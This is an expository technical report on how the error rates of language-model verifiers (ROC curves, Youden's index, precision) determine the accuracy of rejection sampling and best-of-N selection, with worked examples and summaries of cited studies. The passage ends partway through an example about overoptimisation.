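# How reliable a verifier of language-model outputs must be: ROC curves and Youden's index

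## What a verifier does and how its errors are counted

A verifier is anything that accepts a language model's answer as correct or rejects it. A language model that gets the same question many times will produce many different answers, some right and some wrong, and a verifier can be used to choose among them. The model that writes the answers is the *generator*, and each answer is a *candidate*. In *rejection sampling*, a program draws candidates one after another and returns the first one the verifier accepts. In *best-of-N*, it draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest verifier score. Developers also use a verifier's verdicts as the reward when they train a model, and to measure how often a model is right.

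Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes: they accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Statisticians already had good tools for describing such mistakes, mostly from medical testing and signal detection theory. The two that matter most here are the ROC curve, which plots one error rate against the other, and Youden's index, which combines both rates into a single number. The index is convenient, but people tend to conclude too much from it.

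### Three verifiers and their mistakes

A verifier's verdict is a guess at a candidate answer's true label, correct or wrong. The verdict is mistaken if it differs from that label, which does not depend on the verifier. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical study of rejection sampling and best-of-N with imperfect verifiers, assumes that every answer has such a label, even if nobody knows it.

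Suppose a language model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the verifier is a set of unit tests. The tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If they use only lists of three, five and seven numbers, the verifier will accept an incorrect program that mishandles only lists of even length. The verifier can also reject a correct program. For example, a test that compares printed text will fail a correct program that prints "4.0" where the test expects "4".

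A maths answer checker compares the candidate's final number with a reference answer. A crude one rejects "1/2" because the reference is "0.5". Dorner and colleagues point out that flawed reasoning can also produce the right number. Accepting such an answer is an error if "correct" means that the argument is sound, but not if it means only that the final number is right, so anyone counting errors has to choose a definition first.

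A *judge* is a language model used as a verifier. It needs neither tests nor a reference answer, so developers can use it on almost any task, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, mark two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects. Fiedler then compared the marks with the true labels. A set of outputs with trusted labels, which makes this kind of comparison possible, is called a *calibration set*.

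### Counting the verdicts

Suppose a generator has a *base accuracy*, written π, of 20%, meaning it is right 20% of the time. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are correct and 800 are wrong. Verifier A accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Verifier B is much stricter, accepting 50% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
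| A accepts | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| A rejects | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| B accepts | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| B rejects | 100 | 792 | 892 |

Each rate that describes the verifier's behaviour is calculated within one column. The *true-positive rate* T, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, 180 out of 200 for A. The *false-positive rate* F is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, 80 out of 800 for A, and 1 − F is the specificity. The *false-negative rate* is the share of correct candidates that the verifier rejects, or 1 − T.

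The quantities computed along a row also depend on the generator's base accuracy π. The *acceptance rate* s is the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts, πT + (1 − π)F. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, πT/s, so it is the accuracy that matters to someone who sees only the accepted answers.

*Youden's index* J is T − F. The *likelihood ratio* is T/F, the factor by which the verifier's acceptance of a candidate multiplies the odds that it is correct.

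| | Formula | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | T | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | F | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Acceptance rate | πT + (1 − π)F | 26% | 10.8% |
| Precision | πT/s | 69% | 93% |
| Youden's index | T − F | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood ratio | T/F | 9 | 50 |

Verifier A has a much higher Youden's index than verifier B, but only about 7 in 100 of the answers B accepts are wrong, compared with 31 in 100 for A.

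Real judges show the same reversal. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for policy violations in model responses, so a "positive" here is a violation. Violations made up 8.3% of the 1,000 labelled responses. One judge caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses, for a J of 0.61 and a precision of 32%. The other caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%, for a lower J of 0.49 but a higher precision of 41%.

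In Fiedler's experiment, J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the judge, the subject and whose answers it was marking. The lowest value came from Mistral Large marking biology answers. Its 95% interval, from −0.06 to 0.25, includes zero, so the judge may have done no better than chance on those answers.

### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Papers use "false-positive rate" for two different quantities. One is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is F. The other is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is one minus precision and is usually called the false discovery rate by statisticians. Both have the same numerator, the number of wrong answers accepted. For verifier A that number is 80, which is 10% of the 800 wrong candidates and 31% of the 260 accepted ones.

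Confusing the two meanings of "false-positive rate" can seriously mislead a reader. Suppose a paper reports a rate of 5% for a verifier with T = 0.90, and the generator is right 20% of the time. If the rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, 82% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, 95% are correct. When a paper does not give the denominator, the reader has to work it out from the counts. In this report, "false-positive rate" always means the share of wrong answers that are accepted.

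### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Many verifiers produce a score, such as a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is right. The verifier accepts every candidate that scores at or above a *threshold* and rejects the rest. Raising the threshold never adds candidates to the accepted set and may remove some, so T and F each fall or stay the same.

Suppose a judge sorts the same 1,000 candidates into three grades. It marks 108 as "surely right" (100 correct, 8 wrong) and 152 as "probably right" (80 correct, 72 wrong). The other 740 (20 correct, 720 wrong) get the lowest grade. Accepting only the top grade gives verifier B, and accepting the top two gives verifier A. A and B could therefore be the same judge at two settings, so the large gap between their values of J need not reflect any difference in the ability to tell correct candidates from wrong ones.

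The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve) plots T on the vertical axis against F on the horizontal axis for every threshold. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is so high that no candidate passes and T and F are both zero, to the top-right corner, where every candidate passes and both are one. The three-grade judge also has points at B (F = 0.01, T = 0.50) and A (F = 0.10, T = 0.90). A judge with finer scores would have more points. Dorner and colleagues define the curve as the highest T that any threshold achieves without exceeding a given F, so it can be flat in places but never slopes downward.

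A perfect verifier accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, which puts it in the top-left corner. A verifier in the bottom-right corner is always wrong, so reversing its verdicts would make it perfect. Along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, T equals F, and the verdict carries no information about correctness. For example, a verifier that ignores the answer and accepts 30% of candidates at random is at (0.30, 0.30).

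J is the vertical distance from a verifier's point to the diagonal. It is 0.80 for A, 0.49 for B, zero for the random verifier, and negative for any point below the line. Points with the same J lie on a line parallel to the diagonal, but they can describe very different verifiers. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), a paper on prostate-cancer testing, compares two hypothetical tests that both have J = 0.78. The first has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 80%, and the second has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, a positive result raises that chance to 83% on the first test and to almost 98% on the second. A negative result lowers it to 2.4% on the first test and to 17% on the second.

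The area under the curve, or *AUROC*, summarises a verifier's performance across all thresholds. Hanley and McNeil showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a verifier, it is the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The three-grade judge has an AUROC of 0.92, which measures how well it ranks candidates and doesn't depend on whether the developer chooses the strict or the lenient setting.

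A purely binary verifier has no threshold to adjust. A test suite that passes or fails each program is therefore a single point on the ROC plot, unless the number of tests passed is used as a score. Computing its J requires only verdicts and labels, which Collot and colleagues regard as a practical advantage over AUROC. If the point is joined to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines, the area underneath is always (1 + J)/2, so it gives no information beyond J.

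### Where the curve and the index come from

The ROC curve comes from signal detection theory, which mathematicians and engineers developed in the early 1950s to tell signals from noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox discussed ROC curves in a 1954 paper. Radar helped prompt the theory, and popular histories often trace the curve itself to radar operators in the Second World War, but the 1947 radar study by Marcum that some of these histories cite contains no plot of T against F. The psychologist John Swets later proposed the ROC as the standard for judging which measures of accuracy are valid.

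Youden's index is much older than the ROC curve and originated in the evaluation of tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental forecasting programme in 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were right. G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms.

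Later that year the logician Charles Sanders Peirce offered a better measure in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) reconstructs the derivation. Peirce imagined that an infallible witness answers a fraction i of the questions and an ignorant one answers the rest, saying "yes" to a fraction j of them at random. The share of real tornadoes that get a "yes", T, is then i + (1 − i)j, and the share of tornado-free occasions that get a "yes", F, is (1 − i)j. The difference T − F is i, the infallible witness's share of the questions. Finley's forecasts score 0.523 on this measure.

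Peirce's description applies equally well to verifiers. A has the same two rates as a verifier that judges 80% of candidates without error and decides the rest by tossing a fair coin. B has the same rates as one that judges only 49% without error and guesses on the rest, accepting about one in fifty of them.

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, arrived at the same formula in medicine. He wanted an objective way to rate imperfect tests and to decide whether two tests really differ in how well they separate the sick from the healthy. Researchers were constantly modifying their tests, and he wanted them to find out as early as possible whether a change had helped. He also worried about how sure the experimenter can be that the healthy controls are really healthy, a concern that applies to any calibration set.

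J equals one minus the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates, so it gives the two rates equal weight. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) quotes Youden's 1950 paper as saying that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Youden knew that the harms could differ. Silveira and colleagues report that he said a missed case is especially serious when delay affects the course of the disease, and that false alarms use up resources meant for patients who are really ill.

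Smits shows that J weights individual errors of both kinds equally only when there are as many correct candidates as wrong ones. With 200 correct candidates and 800 wrong ones, one percentage point of T is 2 correct answers and one percentage point of F is 8 wrong answers. J gives these equal weight, so anyone who picks the threshold with the highest J for this generator counts one lost correct answer as heavily as four accepted wrong ones, whether or not they would have chosen that weighting.

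## How accurate the accepted answers are

How often rejection sampling returns a correct answer depends on T, F and the base accuracy π. The formulas below assume that the candidates are independent draws from the generator and that π, T and F are fixed for a given question. The second assumption is a poor approximation for real questions, but the simple case still explains why rejection sampling returns better answers with verifier B than with verifier A, despite B's lower Youden's index.

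### Precision and what it costs

Rejection sampling discards every draw the verifier rejects. Each draw has probability πT of being both correct and accepted, and probability s of being accepted at all. By Bayes' rule, the returned answer is therefore correct with probability πT / s, which is the verifier's precision.

Each draw independently ends the search with probability s, so the search takes 1/s draws on average. Dorner and colleagues derive both expressions for a single question. Verifier A averages 3.8 draws per accepted answer with a precision of 69%, and B averages 9.3 with a precision of 93%. A perfect verifier would average 5 draws with this generator. A takes fewer only because it sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

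*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on solving difficult problems reliably, expresses the same result in odds. The generator's odds of being right are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Acceptance by A multiplies these odds by A's likelihood ratio, T/F, which is 9. The result is odds of 2.25, or a precision of 69%. Acceptance by B multiplies them by 50, giving odds of 12.5, or a precision of 93%. For a given generator, precision therefore depends on the verifier only through T/F. If A instead accepted 45% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, its J would fall from 0.80 to 0.40 and the search would take twice as long, but its precision would still be 69%.

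### Where Youden's index comes in

J appears when we subtract the base accuracy from the precision. The difference is π(T − s)/s. Writing out s gives T − s = (1 − π)(T − F), so

gain = π(1 − π)J / s.

For A, the gain in accuracy is 0.16 × 0.80 / 0.26 = 0.49, from 20% to 69%. For B, it is 0.16 × 0.49 / 0.108 = 0.73, from 20% to 93%.

The numerator, π(1 − π)J, is the covariance between being correct and being accepted. It equals the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, πT, minus what that chance would be if the two were unrelated, πs. For example, A accepts 260 of 1,000 candidates, and 180 of those are correct. A random 260 would include 52 correct candidates on average, so A has an excess of 128. B accepts 108, and 100 of those are correct. A random 108 would include about 22, so B has an excess of 78.

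These excesses are also the accuracy gained per sample drawn. A gains 49 percentage points for an average of 3.8 draws, or 12.8 points per draw. B gains 73 points for 9.3 draws, or 7.8 points per draw. With the generator fixed, ranking verifiers by J always gives the same order as ranking them by gain per draw. That ranking is sensible for someone who pays for draws and wants a lot of filtered output. Someone who reads a single answer cares mostly about whether it is right, and J does not rank verifiers by the accuracy of the answers they accept.

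*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the gain "verifier gain" and treats it as the most that rejection sampling can add. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it the generation–verification gap in *Mind the Gap*. They also define a relative version, which divides the gain on each question by the generator's shortfall from a perfect score. For one question this is πJ/s, so A closes 62% of the shortfall and B closes 91%.

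The gain is positive exactly when J is positive, and J may not be positive when a model judges its own answers. Song and colleagues had models answer each question in two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, 128 times and then judge their own answers. For the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, filtering by the model's own verdicts gave no gain under nearly every method of judging. These models solved some of the problems, but their verdicts did not reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones.

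### A limited number of draws

Nobody samples forever. Suppose the program draws N candidates, returns a random one of those accepted, and fails if the verifier accepts none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a correct answer is

(πT / s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. To prove the formula, Iyengar gives each candidate a random arrival time. Picking an accepted candidate at random is then the same as taking the first accepted one to arrive. The search ends with a correct answer at draw k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 candidates and the next one is correct and accepted. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × πT. Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to N gives the formula.

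The table shows the accuracy for our two verifiers. The last two columns are for a program that returns a rejected candidate when none is accepted.

| Draws (N) | A, no answer counts as failure | B, no answer counts as failure | A, with a fallback | B, with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 33% | 28% |
| 4 | 48% | 34% | 49% | 41% |
| 8 | 63% | 55% | 63% | 60% |
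| 12 | 67% | 69% | 67% | 72% |
| 16 | 69% | 78% | 69% | 80% |
| 32 | 69% | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| No limit | 69% | 93% | 69% | 93% |

With four draws and no fallback, A leads B by 48% to 34%. A is still barely ahead at 11 draws, and B leads from 12. A and B could be the same judge at two thresholds, so the better threshold can depend entirely on how many samples the developer can draw.

The crossover occurs because accuracy depends on different properties of the verifier at small and large N. When N is small, the program rarely accepts a wrong answer. Iyengar shows that false positives can lower its accuracy by at most N(1 − π)F, which is 3.2 percentage points for B at N = 4 (the actual loss is 0.4 points). Accuracy then depends mainly on whether the verifier recognises a correct candidate when one is drawn, so the program does better with the verifier that has the higher T. When N is large,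 even a strict verifier eventually accepts something, so accuracy depends on T/F. A also has the higher J, but its advantage at small N comes from its higher T.

With a single draw, both verifiers do worse than no verifier, because the accuracy is πT, which cannot exceed π. Iyengar found this with software agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports and other issues from GitHub. The agent's first attempt resolved 32.5% of issues. When a language model screened that attempt and the program submitted the patch only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5 of being correct, the rate fell to 25.1%. The model rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them.

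A program that picks at random among accepted candidates can stop at the first one, because accepting more would not improve its pick. Stopping early reduces the mean number of draws to (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s, a formula from *Odds Law*. With a limit of four draws, that is 2.7 for A and 3.4 for B. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave almost the same success rate with 5–25% less compute. Using the saved compute on problems that were still unsolved raised success by 0.56 points on average. The improvement was small, but most of those problems were too hard for every generator tested.

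### Returning a rejected candidate

Many programs have to return something. If the verifier rejects everything, they fall back on one of the rejected candidates, which has some chance of being right. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, work out the accuracy in this case. For N draws it is

π + (π(1 − π)J / s)(1 − (1 − s)^(N−1)).

The exponent is N − 1 because the last verdict makes no difference. Once the verifier has rejected all the other candidates, the program can return the last one without checking it.

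The fallback helps B more because B rejects more correct candidates. A candidate that B rejects is still correct 11% of the time, compared with 3% for A. With the fallback, B overtakes A at 10 draws instead of 12. With exactly two draws, s cancels and the gain is π(1 − π)J. This is the only number of draws at which Youden's index alone ranks verifiers by the accuracy of the returned answer.

Whether to use a fallback depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. With four draws, B rejects all four answers 63% of the time. In those cases, a program with a fallback returns an answer that is probably wrong, when it could have told the user that B accepted none of them.

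### The ceiling, and what false negatives cost

The bottom row of the table is the ceiling on accuracy. As long as F is above zero, no number of draws can raise the accuracy above the precision. A comes within one percentage point of its ceiling after 15 draws and B after 40. Among 32 candidates from this generator, at least one is correct 99.9% of the time, but A cannot reliably pick out a correct one.

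Iyengar reports a similar gap on MATH. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each problem many times, at least one answer was right on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43%. Voting selects answers differently, but it also often misses correct answers among the samples. Returning the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one has an accuracy ceiling too, which depends on the verifier's precision among its very top scores.

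False negatives harm accuracy less than false positives do. A verifier with F = 0 and T = 0.5 would take 10 draws on average instead of 5, but every answer it accepted would be right. The correct answers it rejected would lower the accuracy only if the program ran out of draws. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), which studies programs that regenerate until a candidate passes, makes the same general point that rejecting correct answers reduces throughput but not precision.

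That is exactly true only when F is zero, or when the extra rejections remove correct and wrong candidates in the same proportion. If A's true-positive rate dropped from 90% to 45% while its false-positive rate stayed at 10%, its precision would drop from 69% to 53%. This happens because each time A rejects a correct answer, the program draws another candidate, and A may accept a wrong one.

### Selection as moving probability

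The fallback formula is one result of a broader analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, who describe selection as moving probability. The generator spreads its probability over many answers, and a selection method shifts some of it from the wrong answers to the correct ones. Optimal transport is the mathematics of making such shifts as efficiently as possible, which here means moving the smallest possible share of the probability.

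They also limit how far the resulting distribution may differ from the generator's, reasoning that sampling cannot realistically produce answers the generator hardly ever gives. They measure the difference by the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over answers drawn from the new distribution, and require this average to be at most β. If β = 1, the distribution cannot change. Ordinary rejection sampling multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by 1/s, so it needs β to be at least 1/s, which is also the mean number of draws per accepted answer.

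The best permitted distribution, or target, raises the probability of every correct answer by one factor and lowers that of every wrong answer by another. Its accuracy is π + √(π(1 − π)(β − 1)) until it reaches 100% at β = 1/π. For our generator, the target's accuracy is 60% at β = 2 and 100% at β = 5. The transport cost is the target's accuracy minus the base accuracy, so it is 40 percentage points at β = 2 and 80 points from β = 5 upwards.

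A real program does not know which answers are correct. It can only aim for the distribution that would be best if the verifier were always right. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the accuracy it loses, compared with the true target, is

transport cost × (1 − αJ),

where α depends on π, s and β. It takes different forms in three regimes.

In **the transport regime**, the limit is tight, with β below both 1/π and 1/s. It keeps both the true target and the program's version of it from moving as much probability as they otherwise would. The loss grows as β rises, because the target improves faster than the program does. Here α = √(π(1 − π) / (s(1 − s))). Multiplying α by J gives the covariance π(1 − π)J divided by the product of the standard deviations of "correct" and "accepted", which is their correlation. Statisticians call this the phi coefficient, and machine learning researchers call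 it the Matthews correlation. It is 0.73 for A and 0.63 for B, so A loses less.

**The policy improvement regime** covers values of β between 1/π and 1/s, and whether the loss grows or shrinks there depends on which of the two is larger. A accepts more candidates than are correct (26% against 20%), so the loss grows because its program reaches its ceiling at β = 3.8 while the target keeps improving until β = 5. B accepts fewer candidates than are correct, so its program can keep concentrating on the small accepted set until β = 9.3. The target is already perfect at β = 5, so the loss shrinks.

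**The saturation regime** begins when β is above both 1/π and 1/s, and relaxing the limit on straying any further changes nothing. Here α = π/s and the transport cost is 1 − π, so the loss is (1 − π) − π(1 − π)J/s. Subtracting the loss from 1 gives π + π(1 − π)J/s, which is the base accuracy plus the gain we derived for rejection sampling. This sum is the verifier's precision. The product αJ is then πJ/s, the relative gap of Song and colleagues.

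The formulas give these accuracies for our generator:

| Limit on straying (β) | Best permitted | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 49% | 45% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 69% | 67% |
| 7 | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| 10 | 100% | 69% | 93% |

B overtakes A at a β of about 4.8. As with a limited number of draws, a strict verifier is worth having only if the program can be selective.

Mukherjee and colleagues write that a smaller Youden's index means a larger loss. That holds if the acceptance rate stays the same, but α changes with s, and two real verifiers will seldom have the same s. B has the smaller index but, once the limit is loose, a much smaller loss. The paper also expands ROC as "region of convergence", which can confuse readers because engineers use that term for something unrelated, but its definitions are the ordinary true- and false-positive rates.

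### The algorithms and the experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues compare three methods that draw candidates one at a time. "Accept-if-correct" is their name for ordinary rejection sampling, which ignores the limit β and exceeds it whenever β is below 1/s. Sequential rejection sampling returns any accepted candidate, but also returns some rejected ones at random, just often enough to stay within the limit. Sequential maximal coupling does this only for the first candidate. If it doesn't return that one, it keeps drawing until the verifier accepts. The two sequential methods have the same accuracy and take the same number of draws on average, which at β = 2 is 2.7 with A and 3.9 with B. Mukherjee and colleagues had expected sequential maximal coupling to need fewer draws, because they designed it to move as little probability as possible.

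Two more methods draw a whole batch at once. One is best-of-N with a yes-or-no verifier, which picks a random accepted candidate. The fallback formula gives its accuracy. The other is a batched version of sequential rejection sampling, which does better than best-of-N when the limit is tight, because best-of-N can meet a tight limit only with a small batch. Best-of-N is better when the limit is loose.

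The researchers used one GSM8K question in the experiments, chosen because a small Llama model had got it wrong twice in a row. They collected 10,000 answers to it from each of five models: three sizes of Qwen3, a Gemma 3 model and a Llama 3.1 model. They then simulated each selection method 5,000 times by drawing from these pools of answers.

The Qwen experiments used artificial verifiers, made by choosing which correct and wrong answers to accept so that J and s took preset values. The measured losses followed the three predicted regimes. With Qwen3-1.7B, the artificial verifier took about 8 draws per answer once the limit was loose, compared with about 6 for a perfect one. The Gemma and Llama experiments used a real verifier, the reward model Skywork, with its threshold set to accept 30% of wrong answers.

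This is good evidence that the algebra is right but weak evidence about anything else. Drawing at random from a fixed pool of answers to one question makes the samples independent and the error rates constant, so the experiments could not have exposed a failure of either assumption. The two new sequential methods also require s as an input, and s is unknown for a new question. With wrong values of s, the methods no longer matched each other. Maximal coupling did worse than sequential rejection sampling when the assumed s was too low and better when it was too high.

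### When questions differ in difficulty

Assuming that attempts are independent is usually safe if the program sends the same prompt each time, but not if it adds earlier attempts or the verifier's feedback to the prompt, as many coding agents do. Assuming fixed rates is the bigger problem, because people tend to measure π, T and F over a whole benchmark and then put the averages into formulas that hold for one question.

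Differences in difficulty alone can make an estimate based on average accuracy badly wrong. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries per problem would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Now suppose the generator is right 40% of the time on half the questions and never right on the rest, so its average is still 20%. If A's error rates are the same on both halves, it still accepts 180 correct candidates and 80 wrong ones out of 1,000. But with unlimited draws, A answers 86% of the easier questions correctly and none of the impossible ones, so its accuracy is 43% instead of 69%. B's is 49% instead of 93%. A's precision is still 69%, but that overstates the share of questions answered correctly, because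 most accepted candidates come from the easier questions while the user gets one answer to every question.

Differences in difficulty also make a late acceptance less trustworthy. On a single question with fixed rates, an answer accepted on the eighth draw is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Across a mixture of questions, the easier ones tend to get an accepted answer early, which leaves the impossible ones for later draws. In the example, 31% of A's acceptances on the first draw are wrong, compared with 86% on the eighth.

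Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in real maths solutions. They grouped questions by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted one, and had human experts re-mark a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. When two language models re-marked the solutions, the error rate also rose with the number of attempts but was much lower, at most 24% in the last group.

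## What the shape of the ROC curve predicts

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a single question, a verifier's ROC curve and the base accuracy π determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore select equally accurate answers, even if they score candidates differently. Different parts of the curve matter at different budgets, so J and AUROC often predict selection accuracy poorly.

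### Rejection sampling moves along the curve

The three-grade judge introduced earlier acts as verifier B if we accept only answers it marks "surely right", and as verifier A if we also accept those it marks "probably right". Its ROC curve runs in straight segments from the origin to B, from B to A, and from A to the top-right corner. A program can reach any point on a segment by choosing randomly, for each candidate, between the thresholds at the segment's two ends.

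At the top-right corner the judge accepts everything, so the program makes one draw and is right 20% of the time. Tightening the threshold moves the judge down and to the left along the curve, which costs more draws. If T′ is the slope of the curve at the current point, each extra draw, on average, adds

π(1 − π)(T − F·T′) / (1 − π + πT′)

to the accuracy. The term T − F·T′ is the height at which the tangent to the curve meets the vertical axis. On the segment from the corner to A this height is 0.89, and each extra draw adds 17 percentage points. From A to B it is 0.46, and each extra draw adds 4 points. The segment from B to the origin meets the axis at zero, so further tightening adds nothing.

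The slope at the top-right corner therefore determines how much the first extra draws improve accuracy. If the curve is flat there, a slightly stricter threshold discards only wrong answers, and accuracy rises by π, or 20 points, per extra draw. If the slope is 1, as it is for a verifier that guesses, the first extra draws bring no improvement.

The limit depends on the opposite corner. As the threshold becomes very strict, T and F both approach zero, but their ratio approaches the slope at the origin, T′(0). Putting that ratio into the precision formula gives the highest accuracy that more draws can buy:

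T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1 − π).

For the three-grade judge, the slope is 0.50/0.01 = 50, so the limit is 10/10.8, or 93%. This is B's precision, because B accepts exactly the answers that get the judge's top grade. If the generator were right only 5% of the time, the same slope would give a limit of 72%. If a curve instead starts above the origin, some threshold accepts a share of the correct answers and no wrong ones, so the limit is 100%.

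### Best-of-N uses the whole curve

Best-of-N has no threshold. Dorner and colleagues show that its accuracy is

1 − (1 − π)N ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

Everything after the first minus sign is the chance that a wrong answer wins. A batch contains N(1 − π) wrong candidates on average. For any one of them, F is the share of wrong answers that would outscore it. Because the candidate is a random wrong answer, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the formula averages over that range. To win, the candidate must outscore the other N − 1, each of which scores lower with probability ψ(F). This probability is the sum of (1 − π)(1 − F), the chance that the other candidate is wrong and scores lower, and π(1 − T(F)), the chance that it is correct and scores lower. For a perfect verifier, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − π)^N, the chance that at least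 one candidate is correct.

The whole ROC curve matters when there are few candidates, but only the bottom-left corner matters when there are many. This is because ψ(F) is largest at F = 0, and the exponent grows with N, making the rest of the integral negligible.

For two candidates the formula simplifies to

π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC.

Both candidates are correct with probability π². With probability 2π(1 − π) exactly one is correct, and the verifier picks it with probability equal to the AUROC, by definition. The three-grade judge has an AUROC of 0.92, so best-of-2 is right 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.92 = 33% of the time, compared with 36% for a perfect verifier. The gain over a single draw is π(1 − π)(2 × AUROC − 1). For a binary verifier, 2 × AUROC − 1 equals J, so the gain is π(1 − π)J, the same as we found for two draws with a fallback.

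Language models tend to give only a few distinct scores, so ties are common. Iyengar derives a version of best-of-N accuracy for scores sorted into bins, with ties broken at random:

Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × (share of bin b that is correct).

The sum runs over the bins b, and R_b is the share of candidates that score in bin b or lower. The bracket is the chance that b is the highest bin to appear among the N candidates. With eight candidates, the highest grade the three-grade judge gives is "surely right" 60% of the time, "probably right" 31% of the time and the lowest grade 9% of the time. The accuracy is 0.60 × 93% + 0.31 × 53% + 0.09 × 3%, or 72%.

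### The same limit at a different price

With enough candidates, at least one almost certainly lands in the top bin, so the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the precision of that bin. For our judge this is 93%, the same limit as for rejection sampling. Dorner and colleagues prove that the two limits also agree for continuous scores. The methods differ in how quickly they get there:

| Draws (average for rejection sampling) | Best-of-N | Rejection sampling |
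|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% |
| 4 | 52% | 70% |
| 8 | 72% | 87% |
| 16 | 86% | 93% |
| 32 | 92% | 93% |

Rejection sampling reaches its limit at an average of 9.3 draws, so the last two rows give it more than it can use.

Rejection sampling outperforms best-of-N partly because it stops when it finds a good candidate, whereas best-of-N always draws the full batch. Even with a perfect verifier, the second draw of best-of-2 is wasted whenever the first candidate is correct. That second draw adds 16 points of accuracy, while an extra draw in rejection sampling adds 20.

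If the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. Best-of-N returns a candidate only if it scores higher than the other N − 1, so its threshold is in effect the highest of their scores, which changes at random from batch to batch. Rejection sampling uses a fixed threshold. Suppose that threshold also accepts one candidate in N on average. Averaging points on a concave curve gives a point on or below the curve, so the random threshold accepts no more correct candidates than the fixed one, and usually fewer.

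Some searches take much longer than average. With the threshold at B, about one in a hundred takes more than 40 draws. Rejection sampling is also hard to run in parallel, and the developer controls the number of draws only indirectly, through the threshold. If the developer instead fixes the maximum number of candidates, best-of-N can be the better method because it uses every grade. With eight candidates, best-of-N is right 72% of the time, compared with 63% for rejection sampling at A and 60% at B, even when rejection sampling has a fallback. Iyengar found the same with software agents on SWE-Bench Verified. With 16 attempts per issue, submitting the highest-scoring patch resolved 4.4 percentage points more issues than the best of three fixed thresholds. An issue counted as a failure if no patch met the threshold.

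### When more candidates make the answer worse

The slope of the ROC curve at a given score is the likelihood ratio of candidates with that score. On a concave curve, a higher score is therefore always at least as trustworthy as a lower one. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N accuracy then never falls as N grows. For the three-grade judge, the error rate is

7.4% + 40% × 0.892^N + 50% × 0.74^N.

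The first term is constant, and the last two shrink with each additional candidate. Any concave ROC curve made of straight segments gives an error rate of this kind.

If the curve is not concave, accuracy can fall as N grows, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Suppose we split the judge's top grade by adding a higher grade, "certain", which the judge gives to 5 of the 1,000 candidates. We can compare two versions of this judge. The overconfident one always grades a rare kind of wrong answer "certain", so only one of its five "certain" candidates is correct, while all five of the cautious one's are correct. Everything else stays the same, including the total numbers of correct and wrong candidates in the top two grades.

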